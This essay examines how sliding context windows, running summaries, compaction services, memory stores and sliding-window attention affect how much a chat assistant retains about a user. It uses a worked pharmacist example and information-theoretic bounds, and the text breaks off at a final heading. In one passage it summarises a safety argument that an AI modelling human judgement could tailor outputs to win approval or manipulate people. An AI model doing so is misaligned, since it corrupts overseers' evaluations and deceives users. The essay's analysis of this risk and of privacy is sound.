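# Running summaries and how far sliding-window designs limit what an AI knows about a user

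## The limit a sliding window is meant to set

A chat assistant that runs on a language model can read only a limited amount of text at one time. When a conversation exceeds that amount, the simplest designs drop the oldest part. This limits how much the assistant can learn about the user, because it loses what the user said in the dropped text. Many systems, however, write a short summary of the old text before dropping it, and the model reads that summary from then on. Whether dropping the text still limits what the assistant knows about the user then depends on what the summary includes.

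### Windows and summaries

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens equal roughly 75 English words. A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at one time, measured in tokens. It has to hold the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any attached documents, the model's earlier replies and the reply it is writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text the model was trained on.

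A language model has only its training and the text it is given to work from. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, points out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models have no memory of their own and that developers have to add it as a separate component. A chat feels continuous because the software around the model sends the earlier conversation back to it with each new message. That text grows with every exchange until it is too long for the model to take in at once.

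A sliding window deals with this by keeping only the most recent text readable, so older text drops out as new text comes in. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can work this way. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also describes a setting in an OpenAI programming interface that keeps a fixed number of recent messages, and a function in the software library LangChain that can drop the oldest ones. Text is dropped only because of its age, so nobody has to judge which messages matter.

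A running summary is a short text, rewritten or extended as the conversation goes on, that replaces the turns that have dropped out of the window. *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021) describes an early design. One model processed the latest turn of a dialogue and either recorded any new information that seemed pertinent or indicated that there was none. A second model could use those notes when generating a reply. The system's long-term memory stored the notes instead of the raw dialogue.

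Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, made the procedure into a loop. The memory starts out empty. At the end of each session the model receives three things, namely the session that has just finished (S), the previous memory (M) and a fixed instruction (P), and from these it writes a new memory:

Mᵢ = LLM(Sᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁, P)

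In the next session, the model bases its replies on the current messages and the latest memory, without rereading earlier sessions. In the paper's example, the memory first records that the chatbot's character enjoys walking and running, and one session later it also records that the character has joined a gym. Because each memory depends only on the session and the memory just before it, a fact from session 1 can reach session 10 only if every memory in between repeats it or someone brings it up again.

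A summarise-then-discard design summarises old text and then removes that text from what the model reads. Replacing a system's accumulated context with a shorter version is called compaction, and by late 2026 it was a standard feature. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary and can keep the last few turns word for word. OpenAI sells a similar one. Tirmazi and colleagues studied agents, which are programs that carry out a task by calling a language model repeatedly. They found that popular coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all rely on summaries. Each new compaction in these agents builds on the previous summary.

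The agents could summarise the full history afresh for each question, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, a single question would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5.

The model no longer reads text that a sliding window discards, but the provider may still store it. In *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Anthropic tells customers that it preserves their full chat history even after Claude has summarised the earlier parts.

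### Why a designer might want a cap

Most developers shorten the context for practical reasons. Long inputs cost more, and models tend to reason less well as the input grows, an effect called context rot. Developers run into the hard limit on context length much less often than they used to. In 2023 Wang and colleagues counted 8,000 and 16,000 tokens as large windows; Anthropic now offers a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, on most of its current models. A designer who gives a chat assistant a small window today has usually chosen to. Some may choose one partly because the assistant will then know less about its user, and there are two arguments for this.

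One argument comes from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged researchers to put more work into advanced AI that does not model people at all. Their main argument is that people can check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a city, and the people in charge test the design on invented data and like the results. If the AI has no model of human judgement, the design is probably good, because the AI had little information about what people find convincing. If it does have such a model, it may have fitted the design to their approval, which makes that approval weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the material, and whose result shows mostly that they can pass exams rather than how much they know.

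They add that a good psychological model of the people involved makes manipulation easier, since it helps predict what they will overlook. Ordinary programming errors also become more dangerous. If a mistake flips the sign of a system's goal, so that it pursues the opposite of what its builders intended, the result is likely to be much worse when the goal concerns human preferences than when it concerns solving puzzles.

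Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to get useful work out of a system that knows nothing about what people want. They also concede that even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them, as when the task is to design a transit system for human passengers.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument only partly supports a small window in a chat assistant. Their proposal concerns how to build and train very capable systems, and they single out training on human text as likely to produce models of humans. Today's assistants have all had that training before the first user types a word, so a small window could at most stop a general picture of people from becoming a detailed picture of one person. That still seems worth something, because an assistant with notes on what has persuaded a particular user in the past is better placed to persuade that user to accept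 a bad answer. But Kumar and Garrabrant also hold that if modelling humans is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, so it is unclear whether they would support a partial limit.

Data protection law provides a more direct motive. Under the data minimisation principle in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Under the storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires, with some exceptions for archives and research. According to the preamble, organisations should keep the storage period to a strict minimum and set time limits for erasure or periodic review. California has a comparable minimisation rule, according to Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation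 in machine learning. They also stress that personal data in these laws includes anything that someone could link to a person indirectly, not just names and social security numbers.

Regulators have begun to apply these principles to AI systems with memory. The AEPD holds that an agent's memory should store the minimum the agent needs to operate, and it explicitly applies this limit to information from which someone could infer a profile of the user. Britain's regulator, the ICO, in *Data protection and privacy risks* (2026), warns organisations against giving an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some people in the industry told the ICO that they favour a more open approach, arguing that context helps an agent learn and give more personal results. That disagreement will persist, because memory is much of what makes an assistant pleasant to use over many months.

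A sliding window suits storage limitation better than minimisation because it drops old text automatically, but by token count rather than need. A health assistant with a sliding window might keep this morning's gossip about a neighbour and lose last month's mention of a drug allergy. A running summary tends to suit minimisation better than storage limitation, since it holds far less text than the conversation did but may hold it indefinitely. Neither design affects any transcript the operator may have stored, which is subject to the same law.

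### The argument for the cap

The case that a sliding window caps what a system can know about its user has three steps:

1. Only text in the window affects the system's output.
2. Old text leaves the window.
3. So the system's knowledge of the user never exceeds one window's worth.

"Knowledge" in this argument need only mean information about the user that can affect what the system writes.

For a sliding window with nothing added, the argument is sound or close to it. Step 2 describes how the design works. Step 1 needs a small qualification because the model also has what it learned in training, but that is the same for every user and would seldom include anything about a private individual. Step 1 also assumes that the developer has not given the model another source of information about the user, such as a saved profile or a search over old chats.

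A running summary puts step 1 in doubt, because something the user said two months ago can still affect today's answer after the original words have left the window. A defender of the argument might reply that the summary is also text in the window, so step 1 is true after all. That is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. Old text leaves the window, as step 2 requires, while some of its content stays behind in other words. Step 3 then limits only the amount of text the model reads at any given moment. That text need not be about recent events, and "one window's worth" can now include many more facts about the user. Eight thousand tokens of ordinary chat may contain three or four facts about the speaker, whereas a few hundred tokens of notes can consist almost entirely of such facts.

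What the notes contain depends on the summariser's instructions. Wang and colleagues wanted consistent conversation over many sessions, so it makes sense that their prompt has the model keep track of "key personality information" about the user and the chatbot, in at most 20 sentences. But that instruction is very poorly suited to a window meant to keep the system ignorant of its user, because the summary drops the small talk and keeps the personal details. A coding agent's summariser does different work and may have no reason to record anything about the programmer's family. There is still a general pressure to keep things because, as Tirmazi and colleagues observe, the system has to commit to a summary before the next question arrives, and the model can't use anything left out. When it is unclear which personal details will matter later, that is some reason to keep them all, as far as space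 allows.

### A pharmacist and sixty sessions

Suppose a hospital pharmacist in a town of 9,000 people talks to an assistant over sixty sessions. Each session is 2,000 tokens long, so the whole conversation runs to 120,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words. The window holds 8,000 tokens, ignoring the space that the developer's instructions take up. In session 2 the pharmacist mentions the job, the name of the town and a son's rare illness, and never states any of them again.

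With a sliding window alone, the model can read only the last four sessions' worth of text. The last words of session 2 drop out by the end of session 6. At the end of session 60, the model can read sessions 57 to 60, one fifteenth of everything it and the pharmacist have exchanged. If those sessions deal with a drug shortage, a holiday rota and a birthday cake, the drug shortage hints at the pharmacist's job. A sliding window can't prevent such hints, because people keep talking about their work. But nothing about the town or the illness remains in the window.

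The assistant could also keep a running summary of 500 tokens, about 375 words, and rewrite it after every session, as in Wang and colleagues' loop. The summary would use part of the same 8,000 tokens, leaving 7,500 for recent conversation.

| At the end of session 60 | Sliding window alone | With a running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Recent text, word for word | 8,000 tokens: sessions 57 to 60 | 7,500 tokens: most of session 57, all of 58 to 60 |
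| Summary | None | 500 tokens |
| Older text the model can no longer read | 112,000 tokens | 112,500 tokens |
| Job | At most a hint from recent topics | Stated, if the summary kept it |
| Town and son's illness | Absent | Stated, if the summary kept them |

The two versions are the same size, and the one with the summary shows the model slightly less of the conversation itself. Yet the summary may contain a line such as "Hospital pharmacist in a town of 9,000; son has a rare illness", with the real names of the town and the illness filled in. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, that twelve-word line takes up about 16 tokens, or 3 percent of the summary, so lack of space alone would not force it out. But the summary is rewritten 57 more times between the end of session 2 and the start of session 60, and the summariser could drop or garble the line in any of those rewrites.

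The window in this example is small by current standards. A million-token window would hold all sixty sessions word for word, with room for another 440, so the assistant could find the son's illness without a summary. The three-step argument would still be valid for that window, but a cap of 500 sessions would keep very little about this pharmacist from the model.

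## What carries over after text leaves the window

Step 1 of the argument holds that only text in the window affects what the system writes. To test it, one has to look for anything else that old text may have left behind. The memory state is everything derived from earlier text that can still affect the system's later output, whether that is a summary, a database entry or a set of numbers inside the model. It changes by one rule:

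Mₜ = f(Mₜ₋₁, Wₜ)

Mₜ₋₁ is the old state, Wₜ is the conversation text now in the window, and f is whatever procedure the designer chooses to produce the new state Mₜ. In Wang and colleagues' loop, f is a language model with a fixed prompt. Because each state is built from the one before it, M₆₀ can depend on something from session 2 even if W₆₀ contains none of it. In *What to Keep, What to Forget*, Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) describe memory in similarly general terms, as a smaller representation of everything the model has read. They apply this description to both an agent's notes and the data a model stores internally while it reads.

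One way to apply the rule is to compare two hypothetical users whose last 8,000 tokens of conversation are identical, though only one mentioned a son's rare illness in session 2. The cap works if the system would treat them the same from now on, but if its answers could differ, something has carried over.

### Summaries, notes and stored text

Plain truncation passes the test. The model reads the remaining text afresh, so f produces nothing, the memory state is always empty and nothing from session 2 carries over. This depends on which messages the software drops. Tirmazi and colleagues also describe a setting that removes messages from the middle of a conversation, and with that setting session 2 might stay in the window after session 40 is removed.

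A running summary fails the test as soon as it mentions the illness. Session 2 survives only in the details that the latest rewrite of the summary still contains.

A system can instead summarise each session once and add the result to a list, so the pharmacist's details have to survive only one round of summarising. But the list keeps growing. At 100 tokens per session, sixty summaries take up 6,000 of the 8,000 tokens, and eighty leave no room for conversation. The designer could drop the oldest summaries, which would again limit the system to recent sessions, though up to eighty rather than four. The alternative is to keep the list outside the window and look things up in it.

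Mem0, a memory service for AI agents, stores separate facts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes its original procedure. After each exchange, a language model reads that exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the whole conversation, then lists facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar entries in its database. The model then adds the fact, updates an existing entry, deletes an entry that the fact contradicts, or changes nothing.

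Under this procedure, the entry about the son's illness would probably stay unchanged for 58 sessions, because talk of holiday rotas wouldn't lead the system to revise it, whereas a summary's entries are open to revision at every rewrite. If the pharmacist moved house, though, the system could replace the old town with the new one.

In April 2026 Mem0 switched to an algorithm that only adds facts. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities now stay on record, according to Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for existing customers. The company explains in *The token efficient memory algorithm* that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletions sometimes removed facts that would have mattered later. The redesign, which also improved search, raised Mem0's score on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6. It also gives facts from the assistant's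 messages the same weight as facts from the user, so the assistant's guesses could presumably end up in the database too. Customers can still delete memories or set them to expire.

A store of this kind soon holds more than the window does, so the system has to choose what to show the model, usually by fetching the entries most relevant to the new message. The same method works on raw passages of old conversation. *AtomMem* (2026) combines a summary that the model updates at every step with a database that returns nothing until the model queries it. If the store holds raw text, it contains all of session 2. If the pharmacist then asked about travel insurance for a child, the system would bring the passage about the illness back into the window.

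As with a summary, step 1 remains true only in a literal sense. Which text gets into the window depends on everything in the store, so the two users in the test could get different answers. Designers have a good reason to want such a store. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that a method that can retrieve what it discarded beats one that can't with the same memory budget, and that it wins on the questions that depend on the discarded material.

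The simplest store is the full transcript. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) modified the coding agent OpenCode to save its complete message history to a file before each compaction. The file would preserve session 2 word for word, and the agent can open it at any time because the summary gives its location.

However, the file did not help the agents on PaperBench, a test in which they reproduce machine learning papers. Two models with million-token windows scored about the same with and without it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 with it. Salle and colleagues argue that agents in such tests can use their own working files to recover most of what a summary loses. The pharmacist's remarks exist only in the transcript, so the transcript might be more useful in a chat.

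A transcript that only the operator can open is not part of the memory state, because it can't affect what the model writes. It becomes part of the memory state once the model can search it.

### Repeated compaction in agents

Tirmazi and colleagues describe how an agent builds up its working state and compacts it. The state begins with the developer's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. From then on the agent repeats these steps:

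1. It adds the user's new message to the state.
2. If the state is too large for the window, it compacts the state.
3. The model reads the state and writes a response, which may request an action such as reading a file.
4. The agent adds the response and the results of any actions to the state. If there were any actions, it goes back to step 2.
5. Otherwise it shows the response to the user and waits for the next message.

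Each compaction therefore starts from the result of the previous one, plus whatever has arrived since. One user message can set off dozens of passes through steps 2 to 4, and the agent may compact several times before the user's next message. When Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged between 15 and 28 compactions per run.

Tirmazi and colleagues point out that each further compaction can only discard more, but the agent can still recover a lost detail by rereading a file. This works for a programmer's code, which is in files, but not for the son's illness unless the agent wrote it down somewhere.

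OpenAI's compaction service for developers keeps more of the original conversation than a plain summary does. Its reference page, *Compact conversation*, defines the output as "a list of all user messages, followed by a single compaction item". OpenAI says this item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". The item is encrypted, so developers can pass it back to the model but can't read it, which makes its contents hard to check.

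The user's messages appear to stay word for word. Earlier documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, stated that they do, and that the encrypted item replaces the assistant's messages, the tool results and the model's reasoning. The current guide is vaguer and says only that the output can include items retained from the previous window. But the reference page still lists all user messages, and its example returns one intact except for a missing accent on "café".

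Another forum thread, *Compact a Response with Conversations API*, suggests the same. A developer had set compaction to begin at 10,000 tokens, but the input still grew from 6,993 to 19,260. A reply explained that the service does not compact user messages, so a conversation made up mostly of them hardly shrinks.

The service compresses the assistant's side of the conversation and keeps the user's, so the pharmacist's own words from session 2 would still be in the model's context at session 60. This is close to the opposite of what a cap on knowledge about the user requires. OpenAI also offers an automatic mode, in which developers may drop everything before the latest encrypted item. The pharmacist's words would then be gone, but the item might still hold their content. In a single informal test, one developer on the forum asked about details that only the encrypted item could have supplied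 and got accurate answers.

### Sliding windows inside the model

"Sliding window" can also refer to sliding-window attention, which some language models use. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activation, and updates it through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the token take in information from the activations of earlier tokens. The model caches part of this work, known as keys and values, to avoid repeating it. With sliding-window attention, a token can draw on only the last W tokens in each layer.

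Those recent tokens, however, have already taken in information from tokens further back. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, an early open model with this design, noted that text outside the window therefore still influences the next word. Information can move forward by about one window per layer. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the exact distance. A window of W tokens spans W − 1 steps from its oldest token to its newest, and each of the L layers can add that many steps, so the furthest possible reach is

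R = L(W − 1)

Mistral 7B has 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, which gives it a theoretical reach of 131,040 tokens, slightly more than the pharmacist's whole conversation. If such a model read all sixty sessions in order, a trace of session 2 could in theory still affect its final reply, even though its attention window covers barely two sessions.

In practice the reach is almost certainly much shorter. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes that using distant text this way takes several hops between layers, which is harder for a model to learn. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues mathematically that the effective reach is on the order of one window regardless of the number of layers, because information is diluted and decays exponentially along the way.

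DeLise and Cromelin tested five models. They planted a code in filler text, asked for it at the end, and checked whether the model ranked it above three wrong answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. In one condition, the model read only the last 512 tokens, from scratch. In the other, it processed the whole text in order but kept stored keys and values for only the latest 512 tokens.

With fresh reading, accuracy averaged 27 percent as soon as the code had left the window. With stored activations, some models could still pick out the code:

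| Model | Code 2 tokens before the window | Code 10 tokens before the window | Code 32 to 256 tokens before the window, instruction at least 512 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% | Near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% | 40% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% | 63% |

Stored activations also helped when the code was still in the window but the phrase introducing it was not. In that case, the model scored an average of 40 percent with fresh reading and 96 percent with stored activations. It had processed the code while it could still read the phrase, and the stored activations kept the connection. In a chat, a boy's name might likewise stay linked to an illness after the sentence about the illness has left the window.

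Of the five models, only Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer have published designs that include sliding-window attention, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish that as the cause. The codes were also only about 770 tokens from the end at most, whereas Mistral's theoretical reach with a 512-token cache is 16,352 tokens. Session 2 ended 116,000 tokens before the end of session 60, and nothing in these results suggests that information about the son's illness would survive that far. DeLise and Cromelin do caution that a failure to retrieve the code doesn't prove that all trace of it is gone.

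Many recent models use sliding-window attention in only some of their layers. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, alternates three layers that have a 2,048-token window with one that can draw on the entire text. DeLise and Cromelin cut both kinds of layer to 512 tokens for their experiment, but in normal use the window doesn't limit how much of the text the model can use. Raschka points out in *Sliding window attention* that even where a layer uses only recent tokens, the software may keep the older keys and values in memory.

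### Fixed-size states and weights

Other models compress what they have read into a state that never grows. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H uses layers of this kind in place of most of its attention layers. Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, give the update for a simple version called linear attention:

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ

H is a fixed-size table of numbers, k and v are the new token's key and value, and φ is a function that prepares the key for storage. The formula applies the general update rule one token at a time. The model adds every token to the same table and never removes any, though later additions interfere with earlier ones.

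Newer versions first multiply the old table by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that make old content fade. If a gate stayed at 0.999, a token's contribution would fall to 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and to practically nothing after 116,000. But the model sets its gates based on the text it is processing, so it can keep some content for much longer. Unlike sliding-window attention, this design has no fixed distance beyond which old text can't affect the output.

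Cabannes and colleagues also built models that alternate sliding-window layers with fixed-size memory layers, and tried windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The models with the longest windows were worse at recalling details from long texts. Their explanation is that a model with a long window relies on it during training and doesn't learn to use its long-term memory well. In this design, shrinking the window before training to limit what the model retains could make it retain more.

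Old text can also end up in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Colaco and Lahjouji list this as one way to store context. If an operator trained a model on the pharmacist's chats, session 2 could affect later answers without a summary, database or cache.

### What satisfies the premise

Only truncation with fresh reading satisfies step 1, and only when the system has no store. The software must also discard any activations that older text has influenced, and the operator must not train the model on the conversation. DeLise and Cromelin's fresh-reading condition met these requirements, and the models did little better than chance.

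Even in this design, an old fact can stay in the window after its original text has left if the assistant repeats it. In session 5 the model can still read session 2, and it might ask how the son is doing. That question stays in the window until session 9, and by then the assistant may have asked again. Repeated this way, the son's illness could still be in the window at session 60 without the pharmacist ever bringing it up again. The cap on quantity still holds, because the repeated fact takes up space in the 8,000 tokens like any other text. Anyone who reads those tokens can also see it.

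## How much a short summary can hold about one person

A running summary has to fit in the context window, so its size limits how much the model can learn about the user from it. Information theory can be used to calculate that limit, which applies however long the conversation runs. Even within the limit, a summary can hold far more information than is needed to identify someone.

### Bits and mutual information

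One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Each further bit halves the possibilities that remain, so ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024. The digital rights group EFF gives the general formula in a primer on identifying people. A fact that is true of a fraction p of the population supplies

−log₂ p bits

Learning that someone's birthday is 2 January gives 8.51 bits of information, because about one person in 365 has that birthday. Learning that they are a Capricorn gives 3.58 bits, because about one person in 12 is a Capricorn.

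Facts can overlap. Anyone who knows the birthday already knows the star sign, so the star sign adds nothing. Mutual information measures this overlap. It is the average number of bits that learning one thing supplies about another, and for birthdays and star signs it is 3.58. For a conversation X and its summary M, it is

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

H(X), the entropy of X, measures the uncertainty about which conversation took place. H(X | M) is the uncertainty that remains after someone has read the summary.

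### The capacity bound

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the calculation can also start from the summary:

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ N

Here N is the number of different summaries the system could write. The first inequality holds because H(M | X) can't be negative. The second holds because uncertainty is greatest when all N summaries are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ N.

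Suppose the model that writes the pharmacist's 500-token summary has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Each token is one choice among 200,000, so it carries at most 17.6 bits, and the whole summary can hold at most about 8,800 bits. This limit is the same after 60 sessions as after 6,000, and rewriting the summary can't raise it.

The bound also covers facts about the user. If the conversation is the system's only source on the pharmacist, a summary can't supply more bits about the pharmacist than it holds about the conversation. Colaco and Lahjouji apply the same reasoning to every kind of memory, including stored activations and fixed-size states. So the defenders of the cap are right that total knowledge is limited at any moment. The limit for the full 8,000-token window, including the summary, is about 141,000 bits.

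Real summaries hold much less than 8,800 bits, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish and meaningful text is partly predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how predictable English is by having people guess the next character of a text. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives his result as 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter and lists later estimates, made by other methods, that range from 1.25 to 1.77. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) uses 1.0, noting that a language model had already reached 0.99 on a collection of Wikipedia articles.

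Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's game with language models as the guessers. With 100 characters of context, the models' results were within his range. The results kept dropping slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, so one bit per character may be somewhat high for long texts. The paper also found that summaries of stories average about 4.5 characters per token. At that rate, the pharmacist's summary has about 2,250 characters and holds a little over 2,000 bits. A dense list of names and dates would probably hold more.

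### Thirty-three bits

The world has about 8.2 billion people, and log₂ of 8.2 billion is 32.9, so 33 bits are enough to single out any one of them. A 500-token summary in ordinary English holds more than 60 times that much information, and would still hold about 34 times as much if English carried only half a bit per character.

EFF works through an example with population figures from 2007, when 32.6 bits were enough to identify one person. Living in a Louisville, Kentucky, postcode with 452 residents gives 23.81 bits. A birthday adds 8.51 and gender adds one, for a total of 33.32. Living in the Beverly Hills postcode 90210 gives only 18.21 bits, because it has 21,733 residents.

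The name of the pharmacist's town, which has 9,000 residents, supplies 19.8 bits. If four of those residents are hospital pharmacists, the job adds another 11.1 bits. About two more bits are needed to identify which of the four it is, and a son's rare illness would almost certainly supply them.

ITIF's *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), a commentary from a technology policy think tank, accepts this arithmetic but objects to what privacy advocates conclude from it. Recognising that two records concern the same person doesn't reveal who that person is. Naming them requires a second source that links the facts to an identity. A favourite colour identifies someone only if such a source exists and no one else in it likes the same colour. The objection is fair, because the 33-bit figure is the amount of information that is enough in principle and doesn't show that anyone could use it.

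In another respect, the figure understates how much a few bits can convey, because bits measure surprise, not the number of facts. A model that reads the name of the town can work out the likely language, currency and climate, and none of these requires extra bits. If the model can search the web, a full name in the summary may let it find far more about the user than the summary could hold.

A designer would have to limit the summary to about 23 bits to keep it from narrowing the user down to fewer than 1,000 people. That is about 23 characters of ordinary English, roughly the length of "Hospital pharmacist, 50". An assistant could hardly continue a conversation from a note that short.

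Even a 23-bit limit would protect people only on average. A one-bit memory that records whether the user is the King of Norway would identify him completely, while revealing almost nothing about anyone else. Similarly, a 23-bit memory has about 8.4 million possible values, and a designer could assign most of them to particular people.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Birthday | 8.5 |
| Name of a town of 9,000 people | 19.8 |
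| Enough to narrow the world to 1,000 people | 23 |
| Enough to single out one person | 33 |
| 500-token summary, ordinary English | About 2,250 |
| 500-token summary, upper bound | About 8,800 |
| 8,000-token window, ordinary English | About 36,000 |
| All sixty sessions, ordinary English | About 540,000 |

### The smallest summary that can answer a question

A related question is how large a summary must be for a model to answer particular questions from it. Computer scientists studied this long before chat assistants existed, as a problem about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has some data and sends Bob one message, without knowing what he will be asked. Bob then receives a question about the data and has to answer it from her message alone. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer reliably.

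Suppose a conversation reveals the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the pharmacist, such as whether they own a dog. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers. If Bob may have to answer any one of the ten questions, Alice must send him ten bits. With nine, she would have only 512 different messages, so at least two sets of answers would share the same message. Those two sets differ on at least one question, and if Bob is asked that question, his answer will be wrong for one of them. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) use this argument for a similar problem.

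Allowing occasional mistakes doesn't help much. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) cites a standard result that, with a constant error rate, the message must still grow in proportion to M, the number of stored bits. But one bit is enough if Alice knows in advance which of the ten questions Bob will get, or if the only question is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

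Tirmazi and colleagues proved that compaction is the same problem as Alice and Bob's. Like Alice, the summariser reads the history and writes a message of limited length before the next question arrives. The model that later reads the summary takes Bob's role. For any set of questions and any tolerated error rate, the shortest summary that works is therefore exactly as long as Alice's shortest message.

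If a user's history contains the answers to 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and the user may ask any of them, no 500-token summary can support reliable answers, however good the summariser. But finding out who someone is takes only a few questions, such as where they live and what they do, and the answers fit in a few dozen bits.

The theorem concerns information, not computation, so a language model may fail to write the shortest summary that would work. It also assumes that whoever asks the question hasn't seen the summary, but a person trying to learn about the pharmacist might well read it first and then ask about whatever it mentions.

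Tirmazi and colleagues also showed that written summaries can store some things in less space than selected excerpts can. Suppose an agent must remember exactly which of 1,024 possible items came up, and each item takes ten bits to write out. A summary can use one bit per item to record whether it came up, for a total of 1,024 bits. A method that only keeps copies of items needs room for 10,240 bits in case all of them come up. So replacing old messages with a summary can let the system remember more in the same space.

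### A test with 15,000 web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues then tested how much detail a commercial compaction service keeps. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses (about 500,000 tokens) and had Anthropic's service compact it. The instructions said the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list, and allowed any form of summary that would reduce mistakes. The researchers then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others from the same dataset, and ran the whole test three times.

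The model was wrong on 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent of the questions, no better than a coin toss. It was wrong on only 2 percent when the full list was still in its context, so compaction had destroyed the information. With the same amount of storage, a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording roughly what is in a set, would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the theoretical minimum error rate was about a quarter.

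The comparison makes the summaries look a little worse than they should, because it counts eight bits for every character. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, somewhat shorter than the pharmacist's. If they held one bit per character, like ordinary English, the same formula gives a minimum error of about 46 percent, which is hardly better than guessing.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested only one service, with one model and one kind of question, and they caution that others may do better. Their result is still good evidence for the defenders of the cap. The summariser had advance information about the kind of question, though not which addresses the questions would name, and it still lost almost everything needed to answer them. A summary of similar size would surely lose most of what the pharmacist said over sixty sessions.

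The summaries did keep the general character of the list. All three mentioned fake PayPal pages, genealogy sites, and many addresses related to Montreal and hockey. The list didn't come from one person, but if it had been someone's browsing history, a note about Montreal, hockey and family trees would have been the start of a profile.

Telling people apart takes far less detail than recalling a long list. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise 20 invented patients' medical records, each more than 5,000 words long. Each summary had to cover whatever was relevant to a particular question. The researchers then estimated the mutual information between records and summaries by checking how much better each summary fitted its own record than the other 19.

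With 20 records, this measure can't exceed log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. A score at that maximum means each summary clearly belongs to one patient. The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models reached it, but the Llama models fell well short. When He and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5 models for three, six or nine sentences, the length made little difference to the score, so three sentences identified the patient almost as well as nine. The longer summaries may still have held more information, since the score can't rise above the maximum to reflect it.

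Larger models also fit more information into each token. A Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters wrote summaries 4.6 times shorter than those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 5.5 times as much mutual information per token. Switching to a better summariser may therefore let a 500-token summary hold more about the user.

### How much and what

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the choice a summariser faces. The rate is the size of the memory, and the distortion is the harm done by whatever it leaves out. Colaco and Lahjouji write the problem as

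minimise D subject to size(M) ≤ B

where B is the size limit and D is the average loss when the model answers later questions from the memory M. The size limit sets only B. The designer also has to decide, openly or by default, what counts as a loss, and this determines what the best summary contains.

Suppose two hospitals use the same assistant, each with a 500-token summary. The first wants it to track drug shortages, so forgetting a supplier's delivery date counts as a loss and forgetting that the user's son is ill doesn't. The second wants staff to feel that the assistant knows them, so the son's illness is one of the last things the summary should drop. An ideal summariser would use the same number of bits in both hospitals but would record the illness only in the second.

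Nobody can calculate D when the summary is written, because the later questions don't exist yet. Colaco and Lahjouji point out that every method relies on a substitute, such as a language model's judgement of what matters. The prompt can steer that judgement, but only experiments can show what summarisers actually keep.

Colaco and Lahjouji also calculate when a size limit must cause mistakes. If an answer has K equally likely values, the chance of getting it wrong is at least

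(log₂ K − B − 1) / log₂ K

Suppose the question is which of about a million places the user lives in, so log₂ K is about 20. With a nine-bit memory, the answer would be wrong at least half the time. With 19 bits or more, the formula no longer implies any minimum error rate, and the pharmacist's summary has over 2,000 bits. At that size, the designer has to control the content directly, for example by restricting the memory to fixed fields.

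### Seeing every version

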